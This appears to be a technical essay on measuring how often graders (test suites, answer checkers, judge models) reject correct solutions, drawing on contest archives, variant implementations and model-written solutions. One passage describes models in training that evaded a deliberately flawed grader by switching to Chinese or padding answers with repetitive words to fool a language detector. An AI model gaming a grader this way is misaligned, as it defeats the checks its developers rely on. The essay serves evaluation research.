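# Measuring how often a grader rejects correct work, using independent solutions and equivalent rewrites

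## What the false-negative rate measures, and for which correct solutions

A grader is a program or model that returns pass or fail on a submitted solution. Graders include test suites, which run submitted code and check what it does; answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a stored one; and judge models, which are language models that read the work and give a verdict. Developers use graders to score AI systems on benchmarks and to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts a task many times and the grader's verdict on each attempt serves as the reward. A grader can err by passing wrong work or by failing correct work. The false-negative rate measures how often it fails correct work.

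Whether work is correct depends on the specification, which is everything the task tells the solver about what counts as correct. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give nearly the same definition in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* for programming tasks that benchmark makers build from old bug reports. This definition excludes hidden tests and anything the task's writer had in mind but left out.

The acceptable set is all solutions that satisfy the specification, whether or not anyone has written them. For most programming tasks it has no end. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, call this set S\* and write Ŝ for the region that a grader actually accepts. A solution inside S\* but outside Ŝ is a false negative, and a solution inside Ŝ but outside S\* is a false positive. The two rates are then:

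- false-negative rate = P(reject | correct) = correct solutions that the grader rejects ÷ all correct solutions
- false-positive rate = P(accept | incorrect) = incorrect solutions that the grader accepts ÷ all incorrect solutions

The vertical bar means "given that". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same conditional definitions in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in RLVR. The false-negative rate is computed only from correct solutions, so adding wrong ones to the sample doesn't change it. If the sample contains no correct solutions, the denominator is zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests RLVR graders on generated cases, reports the rate as N/A in that case, which is right because a zero would suggest that the grader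 accepts every correct solution.

### An example with ties

Suppose the task is to return the k most frequent words in a list, most frequent first. The solver may break ties in any way, and k is a whole number from 1 to the number of distinct words. Here are two programs.

```python
from collections import Counter

def program_a(words, k):
    return [w for w, _ in Counter(words).most_common(k)]

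def program_b(words, k):
    counts = Counter(words)
    return sorted(counts, key=lambda w: (-counts[w], w))[:k]
```

Both programs are correct. In the input tea, milk, tea, jam, milk, egg, with k = 3, tea and milk occur twice, and jam and egg occur once. Program A keeps tied words in the order in which they first appeared and returns tea, milk, jam. Program B breaks ties alphabetically and returns milk, tea, egg. This input has four right answers, because tea and milk can come in either order and either jam or egg can come third.

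The grader, however, accepts only one exact list: tea, milk, jam. The grader author (the person or model that wrote the grader) got that list by running the reference solution, which comes with the task and which everyone treats as correct. The reference solution happens to work like program A, so program A passes and program B fails.

The comparison with one exact list is an over-specified check, meaning a condition in a grader that the specification does not require and that some correct solution fails. Program B is a permitted variant, which behaves differently from the reference solution in a way the specification allows. If someone rewrote program A with a hand-made counting loop and it behaved identically on every input, that would be a semantics-preserving rewrite. It would pass, and testing the grader on a thousand such rewrites alone would give a measured false-negative rate of zero.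 The test reveals the fault only if the solution pool, the set of known-correct solutions run through the grader, contains something like program B.

### Figures that get reported in its place

Published work often reports some other fraction under the name of false negatives. A hypothetical example helps distinguish these fractions. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each with 20 submitted solutions, of which 12 are correct. Of the 200 solutions in total, 120 are correct and 80 are wrong. The graders reject all 80 wrong solutions and 12 of the correct ones.

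| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 12 of 120 correct solutions | 10% |
| Share of all items wrongly rejected | 12 of 200 solutions | 6% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 12 of 92 rejected solutions | 13% |
| Share of tasks with at least one wrong rejection | 1 to 10 of 10 tasks | 10% to 100% |

The marginal rate is the share of all items that are wrongly rejected. It equals the false-negative rate multiplied by the share of solutions that are correct, so it rises when the solvers get better, even if the grader stays the same. Cai and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer 500 problems and found that a rule-based answer checker wrongly rejected 52 of the answers, which they correctly label a marginal rate of 10.4%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the figure as "10.4% false negatives" in a survey that defines the false-negative rate conditionally,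 so readers will naturally take it for P(reject | correct).

The counts allow a rough correction. A judge model that Cai and colleagues tried on the same benchmark wrongly accepted 168 answers, so at most 332 of the 500 were correct. If both graders graded the same 500 answers, as seems likely, the checker's false-negative rate was at least 52/332, or 15.7%. The judge model wrongly rejected 81 answers, which is 16.2% of all 500 but at least 24.4% of the correct ones.

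The share of rejections that are mistakes, P(correct | reject), depends even more on the solver. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct solutions and every wrong one. If a strong solver gets 900 of 1,000 solutions right, the grader rejects 45 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones, so 31% of its rejections are mistakes. If a weak solver gets 300 of 1,000 right, the same grader rejects 15 correct solutions and 700 wrong ones, so 2% of its rejections are mistakes.

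Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, estimated how many of a rule-based checker's rejections were wrong. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, kept the 226,000 responses that had a properly marked final answer but that the checker had rejected, and had two language models re-examine them. Both models judged 87,000 of these correct, or 38.5% of the rejections. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this figure as a share of all model-generated responses. It isn't the false-negative rate either, because the sample leaves out every correct response that passed. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, and if nearly all the responses outside the sample were correct and passed, the false-negative rate was around 10%. That is a rough guess, and responses without a marked answer would push it up, but it suggests that the false-negative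 rate was well below 38.5%.

Per-task figures count tasks instead of solutions, and a task counts as faulty if its grader rejects at least one correct solution. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source Python code, and flag each task in which some reasonable correct fix would fail. The models flagged 23% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same benchmark, 59.4%, but this covers only 138 tasks, which the company picked because one of its models kept failing them. It also counts faulty problem descriptions along with faulty tests.

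A per-task figure helps in deciding which tasks to repair, but it cannot be converted into a rate for solutions, as the last row of the table suggests. If the twelve wrong rejections all fall on one task, that task has an all-reject grader (one that fails every solution, correct or not) and the other nine are sound. If they are spread out, all ten tasks are slightly faulty. Aggarwal and Hu found mild cases in practice. Four tasks that human annotators had cleared were flagged because their tests require something the issue doesn't specify, such as the order of a de-duplicated list or the exact text of an error. Nearly all the leading AI systems pass those four tasks, so although some reasonable fix would fail, hardly any of the fixes those systems write do.

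### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

One wrong solution that passes is enough to prove that a grader is weak, provided everyone agrees that the solution is wrong. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a failed solution alone doesn't show whether the grader is at fault, because the solution may be wrong, and someone has to compare it with a specification in ordinary prose to find out. A log would show Program B's failure as an expected list and a different actual list, just as it would show a bug. On a hard task, most failed solutions really are wrong, so few people check them.

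Reading the grader is of limited help in finding the correct solutions it rejects. Chen and colleagues observe that a reviewer can see and challenge an item that doesn't belong in an answer key, but a missing answer leaves nothing to challenge. When they planted both kinds of error in answer keys, language models reviewing the keys noticed the extra items six to seven times as often as the omissions. In a test suite, the error is visible as a condition that is too strict, but the reviewer still has to think of a correct program that would fail it.

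Catching wrong work also doesn't show that a grader accepts correct work, since a grader that rejected everything would catch all the wrong work. In the same paper, models from the Qwen2.5 family wrote test suites for short Python exercises, and the researchers ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong programs. The suites rejected about 94% or more of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

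The usual precaution is to check that the reference solution passes, and Chen and colleagues have strong evidence that this helps. Among the suites that accepted the reference solution, the false-negative rate fell to about 5% or less, because most of the bad suites contained plainly miscalculated expected outputs, which reject the reference solution along with other correct solutions. But the reference solution is only one of the acceptable solutions. When the expected output comes from the reference solution, as in the word-count example, the reference solution is certain to pass, so running it can't show whether the tests reject solutions that handle ties differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests submitted with a code change are written to validate that particular change, so they have the same weakness.

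### The rate belongs to a population

A false-negative rate depends on both the grader and the population of correct solutions. If an approach accounts for a share *w* of the correct solutions, and the grader rejects a fraction *r* of the solutions that take it, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all approaches.

Imagine a few hundred tasks in the style of the word count. Of the correct solutions, 80% keep tied words in order of first appearance, and the graders reject 1% of these for unrelated reasons. The other 20% break ties alphabetically and fail whenever a test input contains an unlucky tie, which happens to 40% of them. Then

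0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 0.8% + 8% = 8.8%.

Someone who collects equal numbers of both approaches, perhaps out of a laudable wish for variety, gets

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 40% = 0.5% + 20% = 20.5%.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "false-negative rate: 20.5%" cannot tell which one is meant. One might reasonably want the rate for at least three populations of correct solutions.

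One population consists of the solutions that competent people would write from the specification. The false-negative rate over this population measures fairness, meaning how often the grader would fail someone who did the job properly. Aggarwal and Hu base their definition on a similar group, developers who know the code and have read the specification but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. An independent solution is one written under those conditions, by a person or a model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution. Each approach is weighted by how often such people choose it, so a strange but legal program counts for little. Aggarwal and Hu instead ask whether *any* reasonable fix would fail, which ignores the weights and so gives a per-task figure.

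For RLVR, the relevant solutions are those the model in training would write, so the false-negative rate is the share of its correct work that goes unrewarded. That rate changes as the model does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a grader that deliberately rejected every correct answer a language detector classed as English. At first the models wrote almost entirely in English, and the false-negative rate was close to 100%. It then dropped quickly, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to pad its answers with repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both went on to improve at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a sound grader. The grader itself had not changed, but the models had learned to write correct answers that it accepts. A measurement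 at the end of training would therefore have shown a low false-negative rate for a very bad grader.

The same thing can happen less visibly with the two approaches above. If training shrinks the alphabetical programs from 20% of correct solutions to 2%, the rate falls from 8.8% to 1.8%, even though the graders haven't changed. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

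The third population gives every permitted choice equal weight, however rarely anyone makes it. This suits an audit of how much of the freedom in the specification the grader allows, but the resulting rate predicts little and depends on which choices the auditor lists. For example, the list might contain four rules for ties in the word count: first appearance, most recent appearance, alphabetical and reverse alphabetical. On the tea-and-milk input, programs that use most recent appearance or alphabetical order fail. Reverse alphabetical order passes only because it happens to give tea, milk, jam. The failure rate is two in four, or 50%, but it would be two in three if the auditor had left reverse alphabetical order off the list. A list of the choices that fail is probably more useful here than the percentage.

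The false-negative rate also depends on which tasks are in the sample. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions, which gives false-negative rates of roughly 7–14% and 42–65%. They also cite a judge model that rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The measured rate can also be too low if the solutions in the pool resemble those of the model that wrote the grader's tests. Chen and colleagues took test suites written by one Qwen model, kept those that accepted the reference solution, and ran correct programs through them. The suites rejected 1.0% of the programs by Qwen models and 6.4% of those from other model families.

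It helps to record which approach each solution in the pool takes and to keep a separate rejection rate for each approach. Equal sampling then works well, since 20 solutions drawn in natural proportions would include only about four alphabetical ones, too few for a useful confidence interval. Anyone with the 1% and 40% rates can apply weights afterwards to calculate the 8.8%, the 20.5%, or the rate for a population that nobody had considered when the measurements were made.

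### What specifications commonly leave open

A pool of solutions can reveal an over-specified check only if at least one solution in it violates that check. Before collecting solutions, it helps to note which of the following the specification leaves to the solver, and then to make sure the pool contains more than one choice for each.

- **Algorithm.** Sorting all the words or keeping a running top k; a loop or a library call. Tests that look only at outputs should not care, but tests that inspect intermediate steps or call private helper functions do.
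- **Ordering.** Ties, the order of a de-duplicated list, and the order in which a program happens to walk through a hash table, which *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark of rebuilding whole programs, lists among the details that a test might wrongly fix.
- **Names.** Functions, classes, parameters and files that the solver has to invent. OpenAI describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so that many valid solutions fail before any test of behaviour runs.
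- **Messages.** The wording of errors, warnings and log lines, where the specification asks only for a clear error.
- **Number format.** Fractions or decimals, rounding, trailing zeros, floating-point precision. Cai and colleagues show a checker that expected 448/15625 and rejected 0.028672, which is the same number.
- **Behaviour outside the stated inputs.** In the word count, k = 0 or a k larger than the number of distinct words. Chen and colleagues found model-written test suites that demand an exception for inputs the specification never mentions, and a program that returns an empty list there is just as correct.

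## Using solutions written by people

People tend to make different choices where a specification leaves them free, so their programs are a good starting point for a solution pool. Programming-contest sites hold millions of these programs, each with a verdict, and such an archive can be used to estimate the false-negative rate. Where no archive exists, someone who knows the task well can write a few correct solutions that deliberately differ from each other. These can't provide an estimate of the rate on their own, but they can expose grader faults that an archive would miss.

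### Archives of judged submissions

On contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, contestants submit complete programs, and the site runs each one on official tests and returns a verdict. The sites publish problem statements and large numbers of submissions but mostly keep the tests private. Anyone who turns contest problems into a benchmark or a training set therefore has to write replacement tests, and can use the old submissions to check them. The official verdict is the label source, meaning whatever establishes that a solution is correct, and it doesn't depend on the replacement tests.

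The measurement goes like this:

1. For each problem, draw a random sample of submissions that the site accepted.
2. Run each one on the replacement tests, under the site's time and memory limits and, as nearly as possible, with its compiler.
3. Count the submissions that fail at least one test, and divide by the number run.
4. Read some of the failures to find out what caused them.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, did this for five sets of tests. They took 7,538 problems that appear in four existing datasets and drew 26 human submissions for each, half of them correct, for a total of 195,988. CodeContests, the oldest of the four datasets, got most of its test inputs by mutating a few existing ones. For TACO, a language model wrote the inputs directly. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the CodeContests problems but had a language model write a program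 to generate new inputs for each. HardTests, from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), includes inputs designed to break particular kinds of faulty program. Zhou and colleagues added a fifth set of tests, which they wrote with OpenAI's o3 model.

The CodeContests tests rejected 46.3% of the correct submissions. The rate was 31.6% for CodeContests+, 26.9% for TACO, 25.8% for HardTests and 14.1% for AutoCode. All five sets rejected correct programs at more than twice the rate at which they accepted incorrect ones (3.7% to 12.1%), although people who build test suites usually worry about the incorrect programs that pass.

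### Inputs that break the problem's own rules

These tests compare only outputs, not how a program works, yet they can reject nearly half of all correct programs. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to invalid inputs. A contest problem sets constraints on its input, such as a list having at most 1,000 numbers or a graph having no cycles. Contestants rely on these constraints and don't check that the input meets them. If a test breaks one, a correct program may crash, run forever or print nonsense, all of which the specification permits.

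Wang and colleagues illustrate this with topological sorting, in which a program must order the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward. The input is guaranteed to have no cycles, because a graph with a cycle has no such order. Suppose a mutation adds an edge that creates a cycle. The dataset's builders run the reference solution on the new input and store whatever it prints as the expected output. Another correct program that prints something else then fails. The test is over-specified because it unintentionally requires particular behaviour on an input the problem rules out.

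To see how common such tests were, Wang and colleagues used a language model to write validators, which are programs that check a test input against every constraint in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. The researchers then measured the effect on real submissions. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each, for a total of 1.72 million submissions. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least nine tenths of both the correct and the incorrect submissions. If every problem counts equally, these problems alone contribute at least 35 percentage points to the false-negative rate (4,000 × 0.9 ÷ 10,166), so most of the 46.3% probably comes from them rather than from a lower error rate spread across all problems.

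The new tests in CodeContests+ passed at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones on nearly twice as many problems as the tests in CodeContests. Even the smallest version, with about a quarter as many tests per problem as CodeContests, did so on over 80% more problems.

Validators can also be faulty, but only some of their faults cause false rejections. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that was too strict because it barred the value 0 from a list where the problem allows it. That fault throws away valid tests and may let wrong programs through, but it doesn't fail correct ones. Another validator was too loose. The problem allowed up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 pairs of friends, but the validator allowed about two million pairs, the number that 2,000 people could form. A correct program that is fast enough for 100,000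 pairs can easily run out of time on twenty times as many and be wrongly rejected.

Loose validators are also the harder kind to catch. Wang and colleagues ran each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which must be valid, so any validator that rejected one was wrong. They had no automatic way to detect a constraint that the model had overlooked. Zhou and colleagues tested for this more directly. They had the model write 40 inputs, 10 valid and 30 that broke a rule by a small margin, then write three validators, and they kept the one that sorted the inputs best. This should catch more, though a model that has missed a constraint may well leave it out of the 30 invalid inputs too. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) gives an example of a condition that is easy to miss. The solver must find whole-number edge lengths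 in a tree that fit a given array of numbers. One generated test contained an array that no whole-number lengths fit. The validator didn't check for this, and the test failed correct programs written by the model Qwen3-32B.

### Problems with several right answers

Wang and colleagues give a second reason for the near-total rejection on those 4,000 problems. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one output, and CodeContests has no special way to judge them. A graph with *n* nodes can have as many as *n*! valid topological orders, which is too many to store. A checker solves this by testing whether the output has the required properties. For topological sorting, it confirms that every edge in the graph points forward in the submitted order.

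Shi and colleagues discuss a simpler example from Codeforces. The program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. For 123456, both 12-34-56 and 123-456 are correct. A checker only needs to confirm that each group has two or three digits and that the groups together form the original number. A checker that instead compares the output with one stored string rejects every correct solution that splits the number differently.

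Language models write these checkers too, and Wang and colleagues observed that the checkers more often reject right answers than accept wrong ones. To guard against mistakes, they ran each checker on the sample output from the problem statement. This has the same weakness as running only the reference solution through a test suite. A better test needs at least one valid output that differs from the sample. Shi and colleagues had one model search for such outputs, on inputs small enough to work out by hand, and had a second model confirm each output before anyone changed the checker.

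They took 1,000 ordinary problems and 1,000 that need a special checker, removed every invalid input, and used their repaired checkers for the second group. They ran only C++ submissions, on a copy of the official Codeforces compiler setup, to avoid spurious timeouts from a slow or different machine. The CodeContests tests then rejected 1.0% of correct submissions on the ordinary problems and 15.3% on the others. If a quarter of the problems needed a special checker, as on Codeforces, the overall rate would be 0.75 × 1.0% + 0.25 × 15.3%, or about 4.6%. Zhou and colleagues measured 46.3%. Removing invalid inputs can't explain the whole difference, because the problems, the languages and probably the compilers differed as well. But a third of the dataset's inputs were invalid, and they very likely caused most of its false rejections.

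Removing invalid inputs also barely reduced the detection of incorrect submissions. On the problems with special checkers, Shi and colleagues found that the repaired validators lowered the share that CodeContests+ caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, since some incorrect programs had been failing only because the input was invalid.

Timeouts involve a harder trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran verified-correct solutions through generated tests as a control and removed the tests on which many runs timed out. This filtering let correct solutions pass again, but it could also do the same for some incorrect ones. A large valid input that makes a slow program time out is a good test, but from the log alone it looks the same as an input larger than the problem allows.

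### Different rates for the same tests

At least three groups have run human submissions through the same well-known test sets, and their false-negative rates differ widely. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used about 11 million correct and incorrect submissions in *CodeContests-O*. Like Shi and colleagues, they report the share of correct submissions that pass, so the table subtracts both groups' figures from 100% to get false-negative rates.

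| Tests | Zhou and colleagues | Cai, Zhu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems | Shi and colleagues, special-checker problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 14.3% to 16.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| TACO | 26.9% | not tested | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 31.9% | 1.7% | 13.4% |

Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs first, which explains why the rates in their columns are so low. They also attribute some of the remaining rejections to errors in the official verdicts. The gap between the first two columns is harder to explain. HardTests has the lowest rate of the four in one column and the highest in the other.

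One difference is that Cai, Zhu and colleagues dropped any correct submission that failed the public sample tests. If a sample has several right answers and outputs are compared with only one of them, this filter removes the programs most likely to be falsely rejected later. But it can't explain the whole gap. Their pool averages 309 correct submissions per problem, and the one they list for CodeContests+ averages 373, so the filter removed about 17%. Even if all of those would have failed the CodeContests tests, removing them would only lower a rate of 46.3% to about 35%, still far above 14.8%.

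Other choices may account for the rest. Zhou and colleagues gave every problem 13 correct submissions, while Cai, Zhu and colleagues used the entire pool, where popular problems have many more submissions. A rate computed over all submissions together would give those problems more weight. Cai, Zhu and colleagues also found that using a checker raised the acceptance of correct submissions in every dataset they tried. The published figures don't show how much each choice contributes. A rate from an archive means little without the rule for choosing submissions, the weight given to each problem, the checker and the compiler setup.

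The range for CodeContests+ comes from the number of tests per problem. The lower figure is for the version with about 25 tests and the higher one is for the version with about 97. A program must pass every test to be accepted, so each extra test is another chance to reject a correct one.

### A rate of 1.2% on newer problems

Zhou and colleagues also report that the tests from their own method, AutoCode, rejected 1.2% of correct submissions on 720 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 14.1% on the 7,538 older ones. Nearly everything changed between the two measurements, so the difference doesn't show that the method improved about twelvefold.

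GPT-5-High wrote the tests in one case and o3 in the other. The submissions to the newer problems came from language models, not people. The older problems had passed the filters of four datasets and included no interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge. The newer set was unfiltered. Zhou and colleagues consider the older problems slightly easier to write tests for than a typical Codeforces round, so the difference in problems should, if anything, have favoured the older set.

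The two studies also distributed correct submissions across problems differently. The larger study had 13 per problem. The smaller one had 33 model-written submissions per problem, of which a quarter were correct overall, so a problem could supply from 0 to 33 correct programs depending on how often the models solved it. The 1.2% therefore mainly describes problems that models can solve. It may be the more useful figure for someone training a similar model on similar problems, but it doesn't measure how often the tests would reject correct programs written by people.

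The improvement is even harder to judge from Zhou and colleagues' headline measure, the share of verdicts that match the official ones, which rose from 91.1% to 98.7%. Part of that rise would have happened even if the tests had not improved, because they were always better at rejecting wrong programs than at accepting right ones, and the share of wrong programs went up from a half to three quarters. With the old error rates and the new mixture, agreement would have been 0.25 × 85.9% + 0.75 × 96.3%, or 93.7%.

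Separating the causes would require running human and model submissions to the same problems through the same tests, and then changing only the test-writing model. The smaller study removed one component at a time, but most of the differences are too small to interpret. Removing the step that selects the best validator or the best checker raised the false-negative rate from 1.2% to 1.3% or 1.4%, within the 0.3-point margin of error on the 1.2%. Removing the prompt improvements had a clearer effect, raising the rate to 2.9%.

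### Solutions written to differ

Most tasks have no archive of solutions. In a university course, for example, an instructor may set a new assignment and then grade a hundred programs with one test suite. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2018) studied four such assignments in an accelerated introductory computer-science course. Students submitted a program and a suite of tests for it. The instructors' own suites might miss bugs, so the researchers wanted to add the students' tests to them, but needed a way to tell which ones to trust.

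Checking student test suites against only the instructor's reference solution can let through tests that reject correct programs. When Wrenn and colleagues kept the suites that the reference solution passed on an assignment called MapReduce, the share of student programs labelled faulty rose from 28% to 89%. Many tests in those suites checked for behaviour that the assignment did not require. The researchers call these tests over-zealous. Some supply inputs that the specification excludes, such as an empty list to a function defined only for non-empty ones. Others accept only one of several permitted outputs, such as a search tree with duplicate values in the left branch when the assignment allows either branch. If a student happens to make the same choice as the instructor, the reference solution passes the student's test, but correct programs that behave differently fail it.

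To fix this, the researchers wrote between two and seven additional correct implementations for each assignment, which differ exactly where the specification leaves room. For example, they differ in whether an empty list causes an exception or returns a harmless value, and in whether duplicates go on the left or the right. All of the implementations have to pass a student's test suite before anyone uses it to judge other students' work.

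They compared three ways of labelling the student programs: using the instructor's suite alone, adding student suites that passed one implementation, and adding only those that passed several.

| Assignment | Faulty, instructor's suite alone | Faulty, suites screened on one implementation | Faulty, suites screened on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocDiff (document similarity) | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Nile (recommendations) | 35% | 97% | 35% |
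| Filesystem (file commands) | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce (data processing) | 28% | 89% | 57% |

The extra implementations removed a good many student suites:

| Assignment | Student suites that passed one implementation | Student suites that passed several |
|---|---|---|
| DocDiff | 90% | 81% |
| Nile | 28% | 0% |
| Filesystem | 94% | 71% |
| MapReduce | 79% | 35% |

Wrenn and colleagues don't calculate a false-negative rate, but the first of these tables implies one if the labels in its last column are taken as the truth. Any suite that passes several implementations also passes the one, so a program labelled faulty in the last column is also labelled faulty in the column before it. Out of every 100 MapReduce programs, then, 57 are faulty and 43 correct. The suites screened on one implementation reject 89, which includes all 57 faulty programs and 32 correct ones. The false-negative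 rate is

(89 − 57) ÷ (100 − 57) = 32 ÷ 43, or about 74%.

The same calculation gives 52 ÷ 54, or 96%, for DocDiff; 62 ÷ 65, or 95%, for Nile; and 26 ÷ 74, or 35%, for Filesystem.

These rates are rough. Only 38 pairs of students submitted MapReduce, so the 74% is based on about 16 correct programs. For Nile, no student suite survived the second screening, so the instructor's suite alone determined which programs counted as correct. If that suite missed bugs, some of the apparent false rejections were correct.

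The rates are also higher than those reported by Chen and colleagues, who found that suites written by language models rejected about 5% of correct programs or less once the suites had accepted a reference solution. The rates differ because Chen and colleagues judged each suite separately, while in the course a program had to pass all the trusted suites together. About 30 MapReduce suites accepted the one implementation. If each rejected 5% of correct programs, independently of the others, together they would reject 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Real suites aren't independent, and the students' suites may have rejected more or less than 5%. But a small fault in each of many tests is evidently enough to produce a very bad grader, so pooling tests from many authors to strengthen a suite can also make it reject more correct work.

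### When to write another implementation

Nobody can list in advance every way in which correct solutions may differ, so Wrenn and colleagues use disagreements between test suites to find missing implementations. They label every student program twice, first with the instructor's suite alone and then with that suite plus every student suite that passed all the correct implementations written so far. If the labels differ, the program passes the instructor's suite but fails some student test, and the instructor reads that test. If the specification supports the test, the instructor's suite had a gap, and the instructor adds the test to it. If not, the instructor writes a new correct implementation that fails the test, which disqualifies the student suite containing it. The process stops when both methods give every program the same label.

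This rule keeps the number of extra implementations small, since each one is added only in response to a fault that has occurred. However, it misses correct programs that the instructor's suite wrongly rejects. Both labellings use that suite, so they both mark such a program as faulty and don't disagree. To help find these false rejections, the instructor should run the extra implementations through the official suite as well as the students' suites. If one fails, either it has a bug or the official suite has wrongly rejected it.

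For the word-count task, such a set could contain just three programs. One would keep tied words in order of first appearance, one would sort them alphabetically, and one would shuffle them. On the tea-and-milk input, which has four right answers, the shuffling program would fail the exact-list test about three times in four. Two of the programs could also differ outside the stated inputs. For k = 0, for example, one could raise an exception and the other could return an empty list.

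A set like this shows which choices the grader rejects. An archive or a sample of ordinary solutions can then show how common those choices are.

### What an archive leaves out

An archive contains each approach roughly as often as contestants used it. A random sample from it is therefore good for estimating how the grader treats contestants, but it can easily miss a fault that affects an uncommon approach. If 5% of correct solutions to a problem take some approach, a random sample of 13 will contain none of them 51% of the time (0.95¹³). With 100 submissions, the chance falls below 1%. The risk is greatest for hard problems because they have few correct submissions to draw from, and Wang and colleagues had to leave out problems with fewer than ten.

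Contest tasks also have unusually clear interfaces. The program reads and prints text in formats that the problem statement specifies, so nobody has to invent function names or word an error message. Cai, Zhu and colleagues narrowed the range of tasks further by excluding interactive problems and any that ask for a single function inside a larger program. An archive can therefore reveal a lot about invalid inputs, ties and multiple answers, but almost nothing about tests that import a function by a name the solver could not have known. A low rate of rejecting correct solutions to contest problems is no evidence that the same method of writing tests would work for changes to a large codebase.

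### Tests tuned on the same solutions

People who have a pool of known-correct solutions should use it to repair the tests, but reporting the rate of wrongly rejected solutions on the same pool afterwards is a problem.

Wang, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AetherCode*, collected more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems from major programming competitions, with at least five correct and 20 incorrect solutions for each problem. They combined generated tests with tests written by 67 experienced competitors, aiming to accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one, and they met that target. Because the tests were built to meet it, the false-negative rate of zero doesn't estimate how often they would reject correct solutions outside the collection.

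Some problems have only a few solutions, so some faulty suites could meet the target without any repair. For example, a suite that rejects 30% of correct solutions will accept all of five randomly chosen correct ones about one time in six (0.7⁵).

Cai, Zhu and colleagues tuned their tests in a similar way, though less completely. They showed a language model which correct submissions its tests had rejected and which incorrect ones they had accepted, and had it revise the tests up to three times. The false-negative rate fell from 14.0% to 10.6%, measured on the same pool of submissions that had supplied the feedback. Some of that gain would very likely carry over to new submissions, since correcting an invalid input helps every program, but the gain from a revision that merely accommodates one rejected program might not. The 14.0% from before the first revision is therefore fairer to compare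 with other datasets, and it is barely lower than the 14.3% for the smallest version of CodeContests+.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by dividing the correct solutions to each problem into two parts before anyone looks at the failures. They use one part to repair the tests and leave the other unused until the tests are final. Near-copies of the same program should go into the same part, or the second part will repeat programs already used for repairs. If the final run on the reserved solutions leads to another repair, the next estimate needs fresh solutions, because the reserved ones have now been used for repairs too.

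## Using solutions written by models without reusing the grader's author

A language model can write dozens of new solutions to almost any task, including tasks with no archived solutions. But a language model often writes the grader too. If the same model or a closely related one writes the solutions, they are likely to share the grader's assumptions, which makes the measured false-negative rate too low.

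### How a shared misreading hides wrong rejections

In the word-count task, the solver may break ties in any way. Suppose a model writes a test suite whose expected lists all put tied words in alphabetical order. The same model then writes 20 solutions, all of which also sort tied words alphabetically. All 20 are correct and pass, so the measured false-negative rate is zero, even though the suite fails correct programs that keep tied words in order of first appearance.

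A misreading can also make the model's own solutions wrong. Suppose the task asks only for the words, but the model returns each word with its count. Its test suite then rejects every correct program. A sound label source will remove all 20 of the model's programs from the pool. With no correct solutions left to run, the task drops out of the calculation, which therefore misses the grader's false rejections. If the model labels its own programs instead, they stay in the pool as supposedly correct solutions, and they all pass.

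*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how a model's faulty code affects the tests the model then writes. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave a wrong output, discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and took the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code, where prompting the model to reason step by step made no difference.

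These are missed faults rather than wrong rejections, but they show that code already in the conversation biases the tests toward it. The 25% is harder to interpret because a weak test suite also misses faults its author would never have made.

### Four ways a pool can depend on the grader

The grader and the solutions are most directly dependent when one model writes both, as in the example above. Using another model from the same family is better, though perhaps not by much, because models in a family usually share training data and methods, and sometimes one is built directly from another.

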